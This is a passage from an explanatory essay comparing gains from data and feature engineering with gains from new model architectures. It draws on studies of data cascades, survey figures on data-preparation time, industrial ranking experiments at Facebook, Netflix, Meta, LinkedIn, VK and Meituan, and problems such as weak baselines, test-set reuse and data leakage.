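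Even correcting an error in the data can make a model perform worse. Suppose another team supplies the kitchenware shop with delivery estimates that are always two days too long. The shop's model has learned weights that suit those estimates. When the other team fixes its error without telling anyone, the model treats every delivery as unusually fast and its rankings get worse. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of such an input until the team has tested the new version, although the copy goes out of date in the meantime.

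Features that contribute almost nothing are risky too. In one of the paper's examples, a company introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its model to ease the transition. For some products, the model's predictions still depend on the old numbers. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the model loses that input. Regular ablation tests, which remove one feature at a time, would have shown that the old numbers were unnecessary. Such features build up because teams add them in bundles under deadline pressure, or because a later feature makes an earlier one redundant.

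People often cite "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" in favour of data engineering, and it warns that a tiny gain in accuracy is rarely worth a massive increase in complexity. But it applies the same reasoning to data, adding that one or two innocuous-looking data dependencies can slow further progress. A fair comparison between a new feature and a new algorithm would subtract the upkeep of each from the gain it brings. The paper does not attempt this comparison, and it acknowledges that technical debt has no strict measure.

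### Data cascades and the low prestige of data work

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when teams neglect data. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 practitioners for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. The practitioners worked in or on projects in India (23), the United States (16), and East and West Africa (14). They built systems for fields such as health, farming, credit and wildlife conservation, where mistakes can injure or impoverish people.

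The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a series of compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm further along. They read each transcript for accounts of cascades and found at least one in 92% of the interviews and two or more in 45.3%. They sorted the cascades into four types:

| Source of the cascade | Share of participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 54.7% | Small movements of a roadside camera stopped a system from detecting traffic violations |
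| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model sent anti-poaching patrols to the wrong places because its data lacked most of the attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Field workers left GPS devices recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | Missing descriptions and a changed data format cost a robotics team four months of medical data |

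Many of these problems appeared only after teams had built or launched the product, and those involving the physical world could take two or three years to appear. Teams often had no earlier warning because they measured how well the model fitted the data, which is little guide to how well the data represents the world.

The 92% figure shows that data problems were widespread in these projects, but not that they mattered more than problems with models. The interviewers asked about data throughout and compiled no comparable figure for algorithms. The percentages also count everyone who reported a problem, regardless of its size. Many of the projects had unusually little existing data, since 74% of participants had to collect it from scratch, whereas an online shop records clicks automatically.

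The title quotes a participant who worked on healthcare in India. Participants said that publications about models brought prestige and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and earned little recognition. Their university courses had used small, clean datasets and taught almost nothing about collecting data. The field workers who collected it often had even less reason to be careful. A community health worker in India had stopped taking care with data after finding that its quality made no difference to a salary of 3,000 rupees a month.

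Older evidence shows the same imbalance in research. Munson (2011), in *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*, sorted the papers from two leading 2009 conferences by the stage of a project they addressed, and found that far more addressed learning algorithms than any other stage. Munson did the sorting alone and trusted only the broad pattern, but 84% of the practitioners in an accompanying survey also thought that researchers put a lot or an enormous amount of energy into learning algorithms.

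Better-equipped teams have cascades too. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026, more than half of them in automotive and other safety-critical work. Teams typically owned one data source, one model or one set of checks, and nobody owned the chain that connected them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. One participant analysed car crashes using data recorded by the vehicles. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so the team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the tenth of crashes that accounts for 95% of fatal accidents, and more data from the same devices would not fill that gap.

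Some of these teams now use models to check data. One engineer trains a model on labelled driving scenes, runs it over all of them and looks for scenes where its output differs greatly from the label, which often means that the label is wrong. This method covers far more data than people could inspect. But because the model learned from the annotators' labels, it tends to miss mistakes they made consistently.

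### Where the 80% figure came from

The saying that data preparation takes 80% of the work is older than the 2016 CrowdFlower poll that people usually cite for it. In October 2003 the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets asked its readers what share of their project time they spent cleaning and preparing data. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003), in *Poll Results*, reported 187 responses with a median of around 65–70%. In 2014 the *New York Times* gave a range of 50% to 80%, citing interviews and expert estimates.

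In CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report*, the 60% for cleaning and organising data and the 19% for collecting it are shares of respondents, not of working time. The report describes its chart as showing "what data scientists spend the most time doing", and explains that three out of five respondents spent the most time on cleaning and organising data. If every respondent had spent 30% of the week on cleaning and less on each other task, the chart would have shown 100% for cleaning. An article in *Forbes*, which Angela Guess quoted on Dataversity, misreported the figures as percentages of working time and added them up to "around 80%". The article put the number of respondents at about 80.

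| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDnuggets, 2003 | 187 | Share of project time spent on cleaning and preparation | Median around 65–70% |
| Munson, 2010–11 | 57 | Share of one project's time spent on each of six steps | Medians of 20% for collecting data, 20% for preparing it and 14% for learning a model |
| CrowdFlower, 2016 | About 80 | Task that takes the most time | 60% named cleaning and organising, 19% named collecting |

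Munson also reprints a survey of 265 data miners by the consultancy Rexer Analytics, in which accessing and preparing data took 36% of the time and generating models 20%. In a 2020 survey by the software company Anaconda, which *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds* summarises, cleaning data took a little over a quarter of the day and loading it took 19%. Selecting models, training them and deploying them took 11% to 12% each. These shares depend heavily on how the tasks are grouped. Munson listed rescaling and selecting features as a separate step, with a median of 10%, and noted that people commonly count it as data preparation.

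Some of the surveys also came from companies that sold data preparation services. CrowdFlower sold data cleaning and labelling, and its report concluded that businesses should relieve data scientists of such chores. A survey commissioned by Xplenty, another of these companies, found that 30% of business intelligence staff spent between 50% and 90% of their time cleaning data (BigDATAwire, 2015). These companies had a reason to publish high figures, though that does not prove the figures wrong.

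Even an accurate figure for the time spent on data work would not measure its value. Munson asked about time and importance separately. Of the 57 respondents, 51 rated at least four of the six steps as important or critically important to their project's success, and Munson was surprised that collecting and preparing data did not stand out from the rest. Data work can also be valuable without taking much time. Google Play got its 2% gain from what Zinkevich calls a simple refresh, which would have taken little time. And if the kitchenware shop bought a tool that halved the hours its engineers spend cleaning logs, data work would take a smaller share of their time, but the clean logs would be worth as much as before.

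## When companies measured features against models, which gained more?

The best-known published measurements of gains from changing the data or the model come from the 2014 Facebook paper on ad clicks by He, Pan and colleagues, which also described the online joiner. A new way of combining two models gained about ten times as much as a typical new feature, even though the abstract states that "the most important thing is to have the right features", a line that people who favour data work like to quote.

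### Facebook's ad model

He and colleagues measured accuracy by normalized entropy, where lower is better. Let *y* be 1 if the user clicked on an ad and 0 otherwise, *p* the probability of a click that the model predicted, *N* the number of ads displayed, and *q* the share of all displays that led to a click. Then

normalized entropy = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] / −[*q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)]

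The score divides the model's average penalty by the penalty for predicting the average click rate every time. The penalty grows when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. A model that always predicts the average therefore scores 1, and a perfect model scores 0.

A small change in normalized entropy can reflect a large difference in how well a model separates likely clicks from unlikely ones. Suppose customers of the kitchenware shop click on 5% of the items they see. A model that predicts 5% for every item has an average penalty of 0.199 and a normalized entropy of 1. A better model correctly predicts a click rate of 8% for half of the displays and 2% for the other half. Its penalty is 0.188 and its normalized entropy is about 0.95, only 5% lower, even though the click rates of the two groups differ fourfold.

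These are the main effects that He and colleagues reported:

| Change | Effect on normalized entropy |
|---|---|
| Removing all historical features | About 4.5% worse |
| Removing all contextual features | About 0.7% worse |
| Combining trees with logistic regression, compared with trees alone | 3.4% better |
| The same combination, compared with logistic regression alone | About 2.9% better |
| Using the best of five learning-rate schemes instead of the worst | Almost 5% better |
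| Training daily instead of weekly | About 1% better |
| Training on a tenth of the data | About 1% worse |
| A typical feature experiment | A few tenths of a percent better |

Historical features are summaries of past behaviour, and contextual ones describe the moment when the ad appears.

To build the combined model, He and colleagues first trained boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a display, such as whether the user's recent click rate exceeds 5% and whether the ad is new, until the display reaches an endpoint called a leaf. They turned every leaf into a yes-or-no feature and trained a logistic regression on these features. A leaf works like a hand-made cross of two or more features, except that training the trees determines which features are crossed. The abstract reports a gain of over 3% compared with either method alone, but the paper's results show 2.9%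 for the comparison with logistic regression. Both methods were already established, so only the combination was new, and one could also describe it as automated feature design.

The paper's results can be used to argue for either features or models as the larger source of gains. The 4.5% lost without historical features is more than the 2.9% gained from the combined model, which favors features. But that 2.9% is also more than the few tenths of a percent gained from a typical feature experiment, which favors models.

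Neither comparison is fair. Removing every historical feature discards what was probably several years of work by many engineers, whereas the combined model was one project. The equivalent for the model would be to remove it and predict the average click rate for every ad, which by definition gives a normalized entropy of 1. The other comparison sets the paper's best modelling result against an ordinary feature experiment, and He and colleagues did not report what an ordinary modelling experiment gained.

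The result for learning rates has the same weakness. A learning rate controls how far each new example moves the model's weights. The best scheme gave each feature its own rate, which fell as evidence about that feature accumulated, and the worst reduced the rates too fast. Switching from the worst scheme to the best could gain a team almost 5% without new data or a new model. But two other schemes were only slightly behind the best, so most of that gain comes from avoiding an unusually poor scheme.

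Adding features and adding trees also both had diminishing returns. He et al. scored each feature by how much it reduced the trees' error. The top ten features, all historical, accounted for about half of the total reduction, and the last 300 for less than 1%. Most of the benefit of adding trees came from the first 500, and the last 1,000 improved normalized entropy by less than 0.1%.

*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from Meta, Facebook's parent company, where an AI agent looked for ways to improve an experimental ranking model. Two searches confined to the architecture reduced the model's prediction error by 0.44% and 0.58%, and a third that also worked on efficiency reduced it by 2.56%. The first two gains are closer to that of a typical feature experiment from 2014 than to the combined model's 2.9%. These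 results are only a rough guide to what model work can add to an ad system now, because they are the best from each search, come from one lightweight model, and use a different measure of error.

### What Netflix did with the prize-winning algorithms

In 2006 the Netflix Prize offered $1 million to anyone who could predict Netflix members' film ratings 10% more accurately than the company's own system, Cinematch. A team won in 2009. Netflix never used the winning entry, but it did use other work from the contest. The usual account omits that other work and presents the contest as a case of clever algorithms that turned out to be useless in practice.

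*Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) describes the contest from inside Netflix. After a year, a team called Korbell won the first Progress Prize with an improvement of 8.43%. The team had spent more than 2,000 hours on a combination of 107 algorithms, and it gave Netflix the source code. Netflix's engineers picked out the two algorithms that performed best, matrix factorisation and the restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network. Matrix factorisation represents each member and each film as a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

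The contest measured error in stars, as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Matrix factorisation had an error of 0.8914 and the Boltzmann machine 0.8990. A weighted average of their predictions reduced the error to about 0.88. Cinematch's error was about 0.95, so these two of the 107 algorithms provided most of the 8.43% improvement.

Netflix had to rework two algorithms from the Netflix Prize contest before it could use them. They had been built for the contest's 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the code could not adapt as members added new ones. Netflix's engineers solved both problems and put the algorithms into production, where they were still running in 2013. One of the two, matrix factorisation, had become practical on large datasets partly because of a method that an entrant, Simon Funk, published in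 a blog post during the contest, so new algorithmic work from the contest did reach the product.

The final winner of the Netflix Prize blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the winner's new methods but didn't use them, partly because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort of putting them into production. Netflix was also streaming video by then, and its focus had moved from predicting ratings to choosing and ordering the titles on each member's home page. For that, it could use data on what people played, searched for and scrolled past.

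The contest illustrates diminishing returns from algorithms when the data stays the same. It cannot show whether the same effort would have gained more from data, because all contestants used the same ratings. The labels may also have limited how accurate any algorithm could be, because people rate films inconsistently. Amatriain noted that the best accuracy possible with such noisy ratings was fairly close to the prize threshold, which might help explain why the last fractions of a percent took so long.

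According to Amatriain, a better algorithm could be worth millions of dollars to an existing application, and new features from other sources could also improve it significantly. Some of the features Netflix tried had no benefit, while others improved its rankings greatly. Amatriain did not conclude that data beats algorithms. He also warned that a team testing one change at a time can easily reject a useful feature because its current model cannot learn from it, or reject a more powerful model because the current features give it nothing more to learn.

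### Why deep learning at first added little

In the 2010s, Netflix researchers compared deep learning, which uses neural networks with several layers, with carefully tuned versions of older methods. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) reported that deep learning brought no significant improvement at first. Simpler methods remained competitive as long as the models received only a record of which members had watched which videos.

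They explain that extra layers are useful in image recognition because a network receives raw pixels and has to work out edges, shapes and finally objects. A viewing record already identifies each video by number, so the model only has to learn a list of numbers for each member and each video and then compare them. Matrix factorisation makes this comparison with a single multiplication, which a general-purpose network would need extra layers to imitate.

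Deep learning produced large gains only after the researchers added other kinds of information, such as the time and details of the videos. Older methods such as factorisation machines combine features in pairs, so people have to design more complicated combinations by hand. Deep networks can learn these combinations from the data.

The most striking example was how Netflix represented time. People watch more children's videos in the afternoon and more horror films before Halloween. Models usually divided time into units such as days or weeks and learned a set of numbers for each, so they had learned nothing about the following week, when they would have to make recommendations. Netflix instead gave one of its models the exact times of each past viewing and of the prediction. In offline tests, this improved the model's ranking score by over 30 percentage points more than dividing time into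 units did.

The 30 points come from changing the features while using deep learning, so neither the network nor data engineering deserves all the credit. The older models could not easily have used such a feature. Steck and colleagues describe in words most of the four combinations of old and new features with old and new models. In their account, the features and the network were complements, because the network helped little without the features and simple models struggled to use them. However, they did not publish a score for every combination, and some of Netflix's offline gains later disappeared in A/B tests.

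### Filling in the grid

Meta has published a complete grid for one of its ad-ranking models. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, trained a transformer, a type of neural network designed for sequences, on users' histories of viewing ads and buying things. They varied the number of layers between one and four. They also varied the data, representing each event either by ID numbers alone or by ID numbers plus a numerical description of the content of the ad or post, which other AI models had produced from its text and images. The table shows how far each version reduced normalized entropy compared with the smallest one:

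| | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| **ID numbers only** | 0 | 0.07% |
| **ID numbers and content** | 0.06% | 0.178% |

The three extra layers added 0.07% when the model used only ID numbers and 0.118% when it also used content descriptions. The content descriptions added 0.06% in the shallow model and 0.108% in the deep one, so each change added more when the other was present. The Shapley value, which averages each change's gain over the two possible orders of adding them, splits the total into 0.084% for the content descriptions and 0.094% for the layers, or roughly half each.

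Xiong and colleagues go further and call content descriptions a prerequisite for effective scaling. They say that without them, the four-layer model was only slightly better than the one-layer baseline, but that baseline included the descriptions. When neither model had the descriptions, going from one layer to four gained 0.07%, about 60% of the gain when both had them.

These gains are much smaller than Facebook's figures from 2014, but Meta treats a 0.02% reduction in normalized entropy as large enough to affect revenue measurably. A larger version of the system reduced it by about 0.25% on Meta's main ad ranker. In A/B tests, conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want) rose by 4.3% on Facebook's Feed and Reels.

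The experiment still does not cleanly compare data engineering with algorithmic novelty. Adding layers enlarges an existing design and does not require a new one. The content descriptions came partly from Llama, Meta's family of language models, so the "data" side of the grid depended on earlier algorithmic work. The benefit of richer data may also depend on what the events record. In *COFFEE* (2026), another study of ad ranking, adding detail to records of displayed ads made accuracy rise about 1.5 times as steeply with training capacity. But the gains from histories of ordinary posts and videos levelled off as the histories grew longer.

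A third experiment shows how easily a team can fall into Amatriain's traps. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pick, from a list of 100 films, the one a person would rate next. They then added each film's genres to the input. With the full training data, the genres reduced the prediction loss of a version of Llama by 0.5%. With only a tenth of the data, they made Llama's recommendations worse. They also made a model from the Qwen family worse. The decline was especially large for the smallest Qwen model, perhaps because the genres made its input about 30% longer and it lacked the capacity to use them. A team that tested genres only on Qwen, or only on a small sample, would have rejected a feature that helped Llama when it was trained on all the data.

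Chen and colleagues also tested about 30 separate changes to HSTU, a recommendation model similar to a transformer, using a public collection of film ratings. This is closer to a comparison of marginal gains, since each change started from the same model. Five of the changes mainly concerned the input:

| Change to the input | Change in prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Hour, day and year of each rating | −2.1% |
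| Age of each film | −1.2% |
| Past ratings given by the user | −0.4% |
| Descriptive tags for each film | +0.6% |
| Histories of 300 films instead of 200 | +3.0% |

Several changes to the model did better. Widening part of its attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each past film gets, reduced the loss by 7.3%, and using a milder form of a standard technique against overfitting reduced it by 4.5%. Many other changes made almost no difference or made the model worse.

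On this dataset, the best model change reduced the loss more than three times as much as the best new feature. A public collection of film ratings offers far fewer possible features than a company's logs, which limits how far the result applies to products. The ranking of the changes also depends on the metric. The change that reduced the loss by 7.3% increased how often the right film appeared in the top ten by only 0.48%, while a change to how the model treats gaps in time reduced the loss by just 0.8% but increased that rate by 1.01%.

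### When a new model replaces old features

Data and models can also be substitutes, as in the shop whose engineers hand-coded a feature combining pan and hob. With several recent systems, companies have tested how many features they can delete when they adopt a new architecture.

LinkedIn used to rank posts in its feed with a model that took hundreds of features, many of them counts of past behaviour. In *From Features to Transformers*, Borisyuk, Hertel and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a transformer that reads a member's history of posts and reactions directly and uses only seven features, such as the ID of the post's author. For predicting whether a member would linger on a post, the transformer raised AUC from 0.755 to 0.773. AUC is an offline measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

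This result is weaker evidence for architecture over feature design than it appears. While building the system, Borisyuk and colleagues found that most changes to the architecture hardly affected accuracy, apart from those that kept training stable. Most of the performance seemed to come from features and the size of the model. With too few features, the new model could not beat the old system, partly because it had too little information about new posts.

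A later LinkedIn system shows which features a transformer can replace. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) dropped about 80% of the production model's features from the new model without losing accuracy. They had to keep each post's popularity, which improved AUC by 2.5%, because a member's own history doesn't show how other people have reacted to a post published an hour ago. Counts of the member's past contact with an author also helped because they covered a longer period than the history did, but removing them lowered AUC by only 0.3%.

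Hertel and colleagues also replaced individual parts of the architecture with alternatives. Simplifying the final part of the network to a single linear layer caused the largest loss, 1.2%, and most replacements caused losses of less than 0.3%. As in the Facebook study, the comparison is between removing a group of features and exchanging one working part for another. In A/B tests, the whole system increased time spent on the feed by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. Those figures combine the effects of the transformer and its new inputs, which included numerical representations of members' profiles produced by a language model.

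Engineers at the Russian technology company VK designed a new layer specifically to replace one kind of feature. Their short-video service used many hand-made ratios, such as clicks divided by displays. Its ranking model could multiply its inputs together but had no direct way to divide them. Trapeznikov, Gulevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking*, added a branch that multiplies by the reciprocal of an input. In its simplest form, the new layer can therefore produce terms such as

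clicks × (1 / displays)

from two inputs the model already has. On an artificial task that required dividing one number by another, its error was between 129 and 1,620 times lower than the old layer's, depending on the range of the numbers.

VK then deleted all the hand-made ratios from the live model, cutting the number of inputs by 40.1%. In an A/B test, likes rose by 3.25%, shares by 16.26% and total viewing time by 0.33%. Because VK changed the features and the architecture together, the test cannot show how much the new layer would have gained if the ratios had stayed. On four public datasets, Trapeznikov and colleagues gave both layers the same ratios, and the new one still ranked items better. Algorithmic novelty added value here, but the engineers knew what to invent because earlier feature design had shown that ratios were useful.

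The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan had the opposite experience with deleting features. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MTGR*, built a large transformer-like ranking model and tested it with and without cross features, such as how often a user had clicked on a particular item when it appeared. The scores below are for predicting clicks:

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | All | 0.7432 |
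| Best older model | All | 0.7593 |
| New model, small | Without cross features | 0.7495 |
| New model, small | All | 0.7631 |
| New model, large | All | 0.7661 |

Removing the cross features lowered the small new model's score by 0.0136, twice the 0.0068 that the large new model gained over the best older one. Han and colleagues concluded that making the model larger could not make up for the loss. But the best older model already included years of improvements to its architecture. The large new model scored 0.0229 higher than the plain neural network with the same features, considerably more than the cross features contributed. Which mattered more therefore depends on how much earlier model work one counts. The table has no score for an older model without cross features, so it cannot show whether the new architecture depended on them more than its predecessors did.

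The contrast with LinkedIn may come from what the two histories contained. LinkedIn's transformer took as input the posts that members had seen, including a sample of those they had ignored. Meituan's history listed items that users had interacted with. A model can estimate a user's click rate from the first kind of record but not from the second, which leaves out the times an item appeared without a click. If so, Meituan's cross features were hard to replace because they carried information the model could not get elsewhere, and adding ignored items to its history might have made some of those features unnecessary.

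## Why do better research scores often fail to improve products?

Some new methods outperform older ones in papers only because the comparison was unfair, and their advantage disappears when someone repeats the experiment properly. Others do score better on stored data but don't change what customers click on or buy. Netflix, for example, found that some of its offline gains disappeared in A/B tests.

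### The first simple model gets most of the gain

Before deep learning became popular, the statistician David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that simple methods capture most of the available accuracy, and that the remaining gains are often too small to carry over to real use.

Hand picked ten public datasets at random and looked up the lowest error rate that anyone had published for each. The comparison was with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that, like logistic regression, gives each input a single weight. Hand then computed

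share of achievable gain = (*m*₀ − *m*ₗ) / (*m*₀ − *m*ₜ)

where *m*₀ is the error rate from always guessing the most common class, *m*ₗ is the error rate of the linear method, and *m*ₜ is the best published error rate. Four of the ten results were:

| Dataset | Always guessing the most common class | Linear method | Best published method | Share of achievable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
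| Vehicle | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% |
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Heart Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |

The linear method achieved at least 85% of the possible gain on every dataset, and more than 90% on seven of them. But on the segmentation data, it still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. In a product that handles a million cases a day, that would mean 83,000 errors instead of 14,000. A colleague raised this point, and Hand acknowledged it but replied that small differences in error rate are the most likely to vanish in practice.

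Hand explained the diminishing returns with a formula for predicting a quantity from *d* inputs. Suppose each input has a correlation of *τ* with the outcome and *ρ* with every other input. The share of the outcome's variance that remains unexplained simplifies to

*V*(*d*) = 1 − *dτ*² / (1 + (*d* − 1)*ρ*)

If each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input, the first explains 25% of the variance in the outcome. The second adds 8.3 percentage points, the third 4.2 and the fourth 2.5. Each would have explained 25% by itself, but the later inputs overlap with the earlier ones, as the kitchenware shop's thirtieth feature did.

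Hand used this example to argue against elaborate models, but it is about adding inputs, so it applies at least as well to data work. If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, the returns don't diminish, and each input adds the full 25 points until four of them explain everything. A team that has run out of useful variations on its existing features may therefore still gain a lot from a new kind of information.

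### When the world changes after training

Small gains are fragile partly because the data a model learns from differs from the data it is later used on. Hand illustrated this with unsecured 24-month loans from a large British bank, taken out between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear model and a decision tree on half of the first 5,000 customers to predict who would default, then tested both on later customers, up to the 60,000th.

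The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. A bank has to wait two years to find out whether a customer will repay a two-year loan, so by the time it knew whether the first 5,000 customers had repaid, it would be lending to roughly the 40,000th. The tree would have gone into service just as its advantage was disappearing.

Hand's example is one comparison at one bank, and much of its result comes from the delay before labels arrive. An online shop learns within minutes or hours whether a customer clicked, so it can retrain before customers change much. The example is most relevant to products whose labels arrive late, such as lending and some medical predictions.

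Errors in the labels can also matter more than the choice of method. Suppose a bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, and its records have the wrong outcome for 5% of past customers in each class. An applicant with a true risk of 6% will appear to have a risk of

0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 10.4%

and the bank will turn away a good customer. A more sophisticated model would learn the wrong figure more precisely. Hand added that the definition of the label is often arbitrary. Lenders commonly count three months of missed payments as a default, but might switch to four if economic conditions changed, and a model finely tuned to the old definition would then be answering the wrong question.

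Other statisticians accepted parts of this argument. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that people overhype new methods but replied that some can still be important progress. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's practical experience to give more examples of complex models failing. In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that advances had been substantial and maintained only that progress was smaller than people imagined. He also conceded that the ratio of error rates might be the right measure for reading handwritten postcodes, one of Friedman's examples, because that problem hardly changes over time.

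### How weak baselines create progress

Hand also complained that researchers often test their own new methods, which they know how to get the best out of, while their knowledge of the competing methods may be superficial. He quoted Hoadley, who worked with real prediction problems, on what Hoadley called the "ping-pong theorem". If Hoadley's team showed the statistician Leo Breiman its data and its best score, Breiman could beat that score with random forests, which combine many decision trees. If Breiman then revealed his score, the team could beat it with a segmented scorecard, a much simpler model, so the winner would be whoever tuned last.

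This can produce years of apparent progress. Suppose a shop's old recommendation method finds the product a customer wants 27% of the time with careless settings and 32% with good ones. Three successive papers present neural networks that score 29%, 30% and 31%, and each compares its network with the previous one and with the careless version of the old method. Every paper reports an improvement, but none of the networks would help a shop that had tuned its existing method.

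In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined neural recommendation methods published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of 12 methods, and compared these with a consistent set of simple baselines. Some of the baselines used nearest neighbours, which means recommending what similar customers liked or items similar to those a customer already has. Simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 neural methods. None of the 12 was consistently better than older techniques that also learn from data, such as matrix factorisation and linear models.

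These neural methods all used collaborative filtering, which relies on records of which users chose which items. Netflix's researchers also got little from deep learning until they gave it other kinds of information. The 11 failures are therefore strong evidence that the papers overstated their progress, but weaker evidence that neural networks don't help products with richer inputs.

One of the best-known ideas in this research was to replace the multiplication in matrix factorisation with a small neural network that would learn how to compare a user with an item. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) repeated the original comparison with better settings for the old method, and multiplication outperformed the network. The network could in principle have learned to multiply, but learning this from examples was hard.

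### Choosing the winner on the test data

The same problems appeared in metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. Researchers in this field had mostly been inventing loss functions, the formulas that measure a model's error during training, and their papers reported dramatic gains in accuracy over the years. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave et al. (2020) found that many of the comparisons had also changed other things, including the network architecture and how training images were altered. When they held these constant, the newest loss functions were only marginally better than classic ones, and sometimes no better.

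Musgrave et al. also found that researchers had been using the test data to make choices during training. The proper procedure is to choose between versions of a model on a separate validation set and use the test set only at the end. Suppose that a researcher instead tries 20 versions on the same 1,000 test examples, and that each version has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance moves each measured accuracy up or down by about

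√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 1.3 percentage points

If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 would score about 82.4% on average. A baseline tested only once would average 80%, so the new method would appear 2.4 points better without being any better. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which makes this false gain smaller, but published improvements are often small too.

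Trying 20 versions of a method can also produce a real improvement, because some settings suit the data better than others. The comparison is still unfair if the researchers did not try as many versions of the old method.

### Data leakage

A test can also be misleading because of a fault in the data, however carefully the researcher tunes the baseline. Data leakage occurs when a model has access, in training or in its inputs, to information about the test answers that it would not have in real use. The click count that already includes the click to be predicted is one example. Duplicate records are another. Suppose that 20% of the kitchenware shop's test examples also appear in its training data because customers refreshed the page. A flexible model that memorises its training data gets all of these right, and 70% of the others. A logistic regression that cannot memorise individual examples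 gets 72% of everything right. The flexible model's score is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

so it appears to be four points better, but on new customers it will be two points worse. Leakage can therefore favour complex models over simple ones as well as inflating everyone's scores.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by Kapoor and Narayanan, brought together reviews from many scientific fields that had found leakage and related errors. These are some of the larger reviews:

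| Field | Year of review | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2012 | 71 | 27 |
| Software engineering | 2018 | 58 | 11 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 2019 | 71 | 48 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 2020 | 100 | 53 |
| Radiology | 2021 | 62 | 62 |

The rates show that the problem was common in several fields where a wrong prediction can harm a patient. They are not directly comparable, because the reviewers looked for different errors. They also don't give an error rate for science as a whole, because the collection consists of reviews that found problems.

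These audits cover older papers, so they cannot show whether researchers are more careful now. However, at least one weakness of standard evaluation remained a problem in 2025. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes a study from that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which tested models that diagnose illness from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, but their high average score there hid the failure. Hand had warned in 2006 that patients may differ between clinics in ways that invalidate the fine details of a model.

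### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

A fair test on clean data still measures only how well a model predicts. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) compared how well models predicted with what the travel site Booking.com gained from better predictions. The site was running about 150 models, some of which recommended hotels, while others guessed whether a visitor was planning a family holiday or how flexible the travel dates were.

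Booking.com examined 23 cases in which a new classifier or ranker was compared with an existing one, 46 models in total. The offline metric was AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for rankers. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the right item in a list, so the right hotel scores 1/2 in second place and 1/5 in fifth. Booking.com then ran a randomised trial of each new model and measured the change in a business metric such as conversion, the share of visitors who make a booking.

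Most of the new models had better offline scores than the old ones. But Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports that the correlation between the offline gain and the business gain was −0.1, which means there was almost no linear relationship between them. The models with the largest offline gains were therefore no more likely to bring in extra bookings than those with the smallest.

Twenty-three comparisons are not many. The usual way to find the uncertainty of a correlation *r* from *n* pairs is to convert it to

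*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

then add and subtract 1.645/√(*n* − 3) for a 90% interval, and convert the two ends back. With *r* = −0.1 and *n* = 23, the interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.26. This makes a strong positive relationship very unlikely, but leaves room for a weak one.

### Four explanations

Bernardi and colleagues offered four reasons why a better model might not bring in more business. One is that there may be nothing left to gain. If every visitor who is willing to book already sees a suitable hotel near the top of the page, a better ranking cannot produce more bookings.

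Another reason is that the old and new models may make the same prediction for most visitors. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides explaining the paper, gives an example in which the old model is right 80% of the time. The new model corrects half of the old one's mistakes, or 10% of all cases, and makes new mistakes in another 5%. The models differ in only 15% of cases, so 85% of visitors see the same page whichever model is running.

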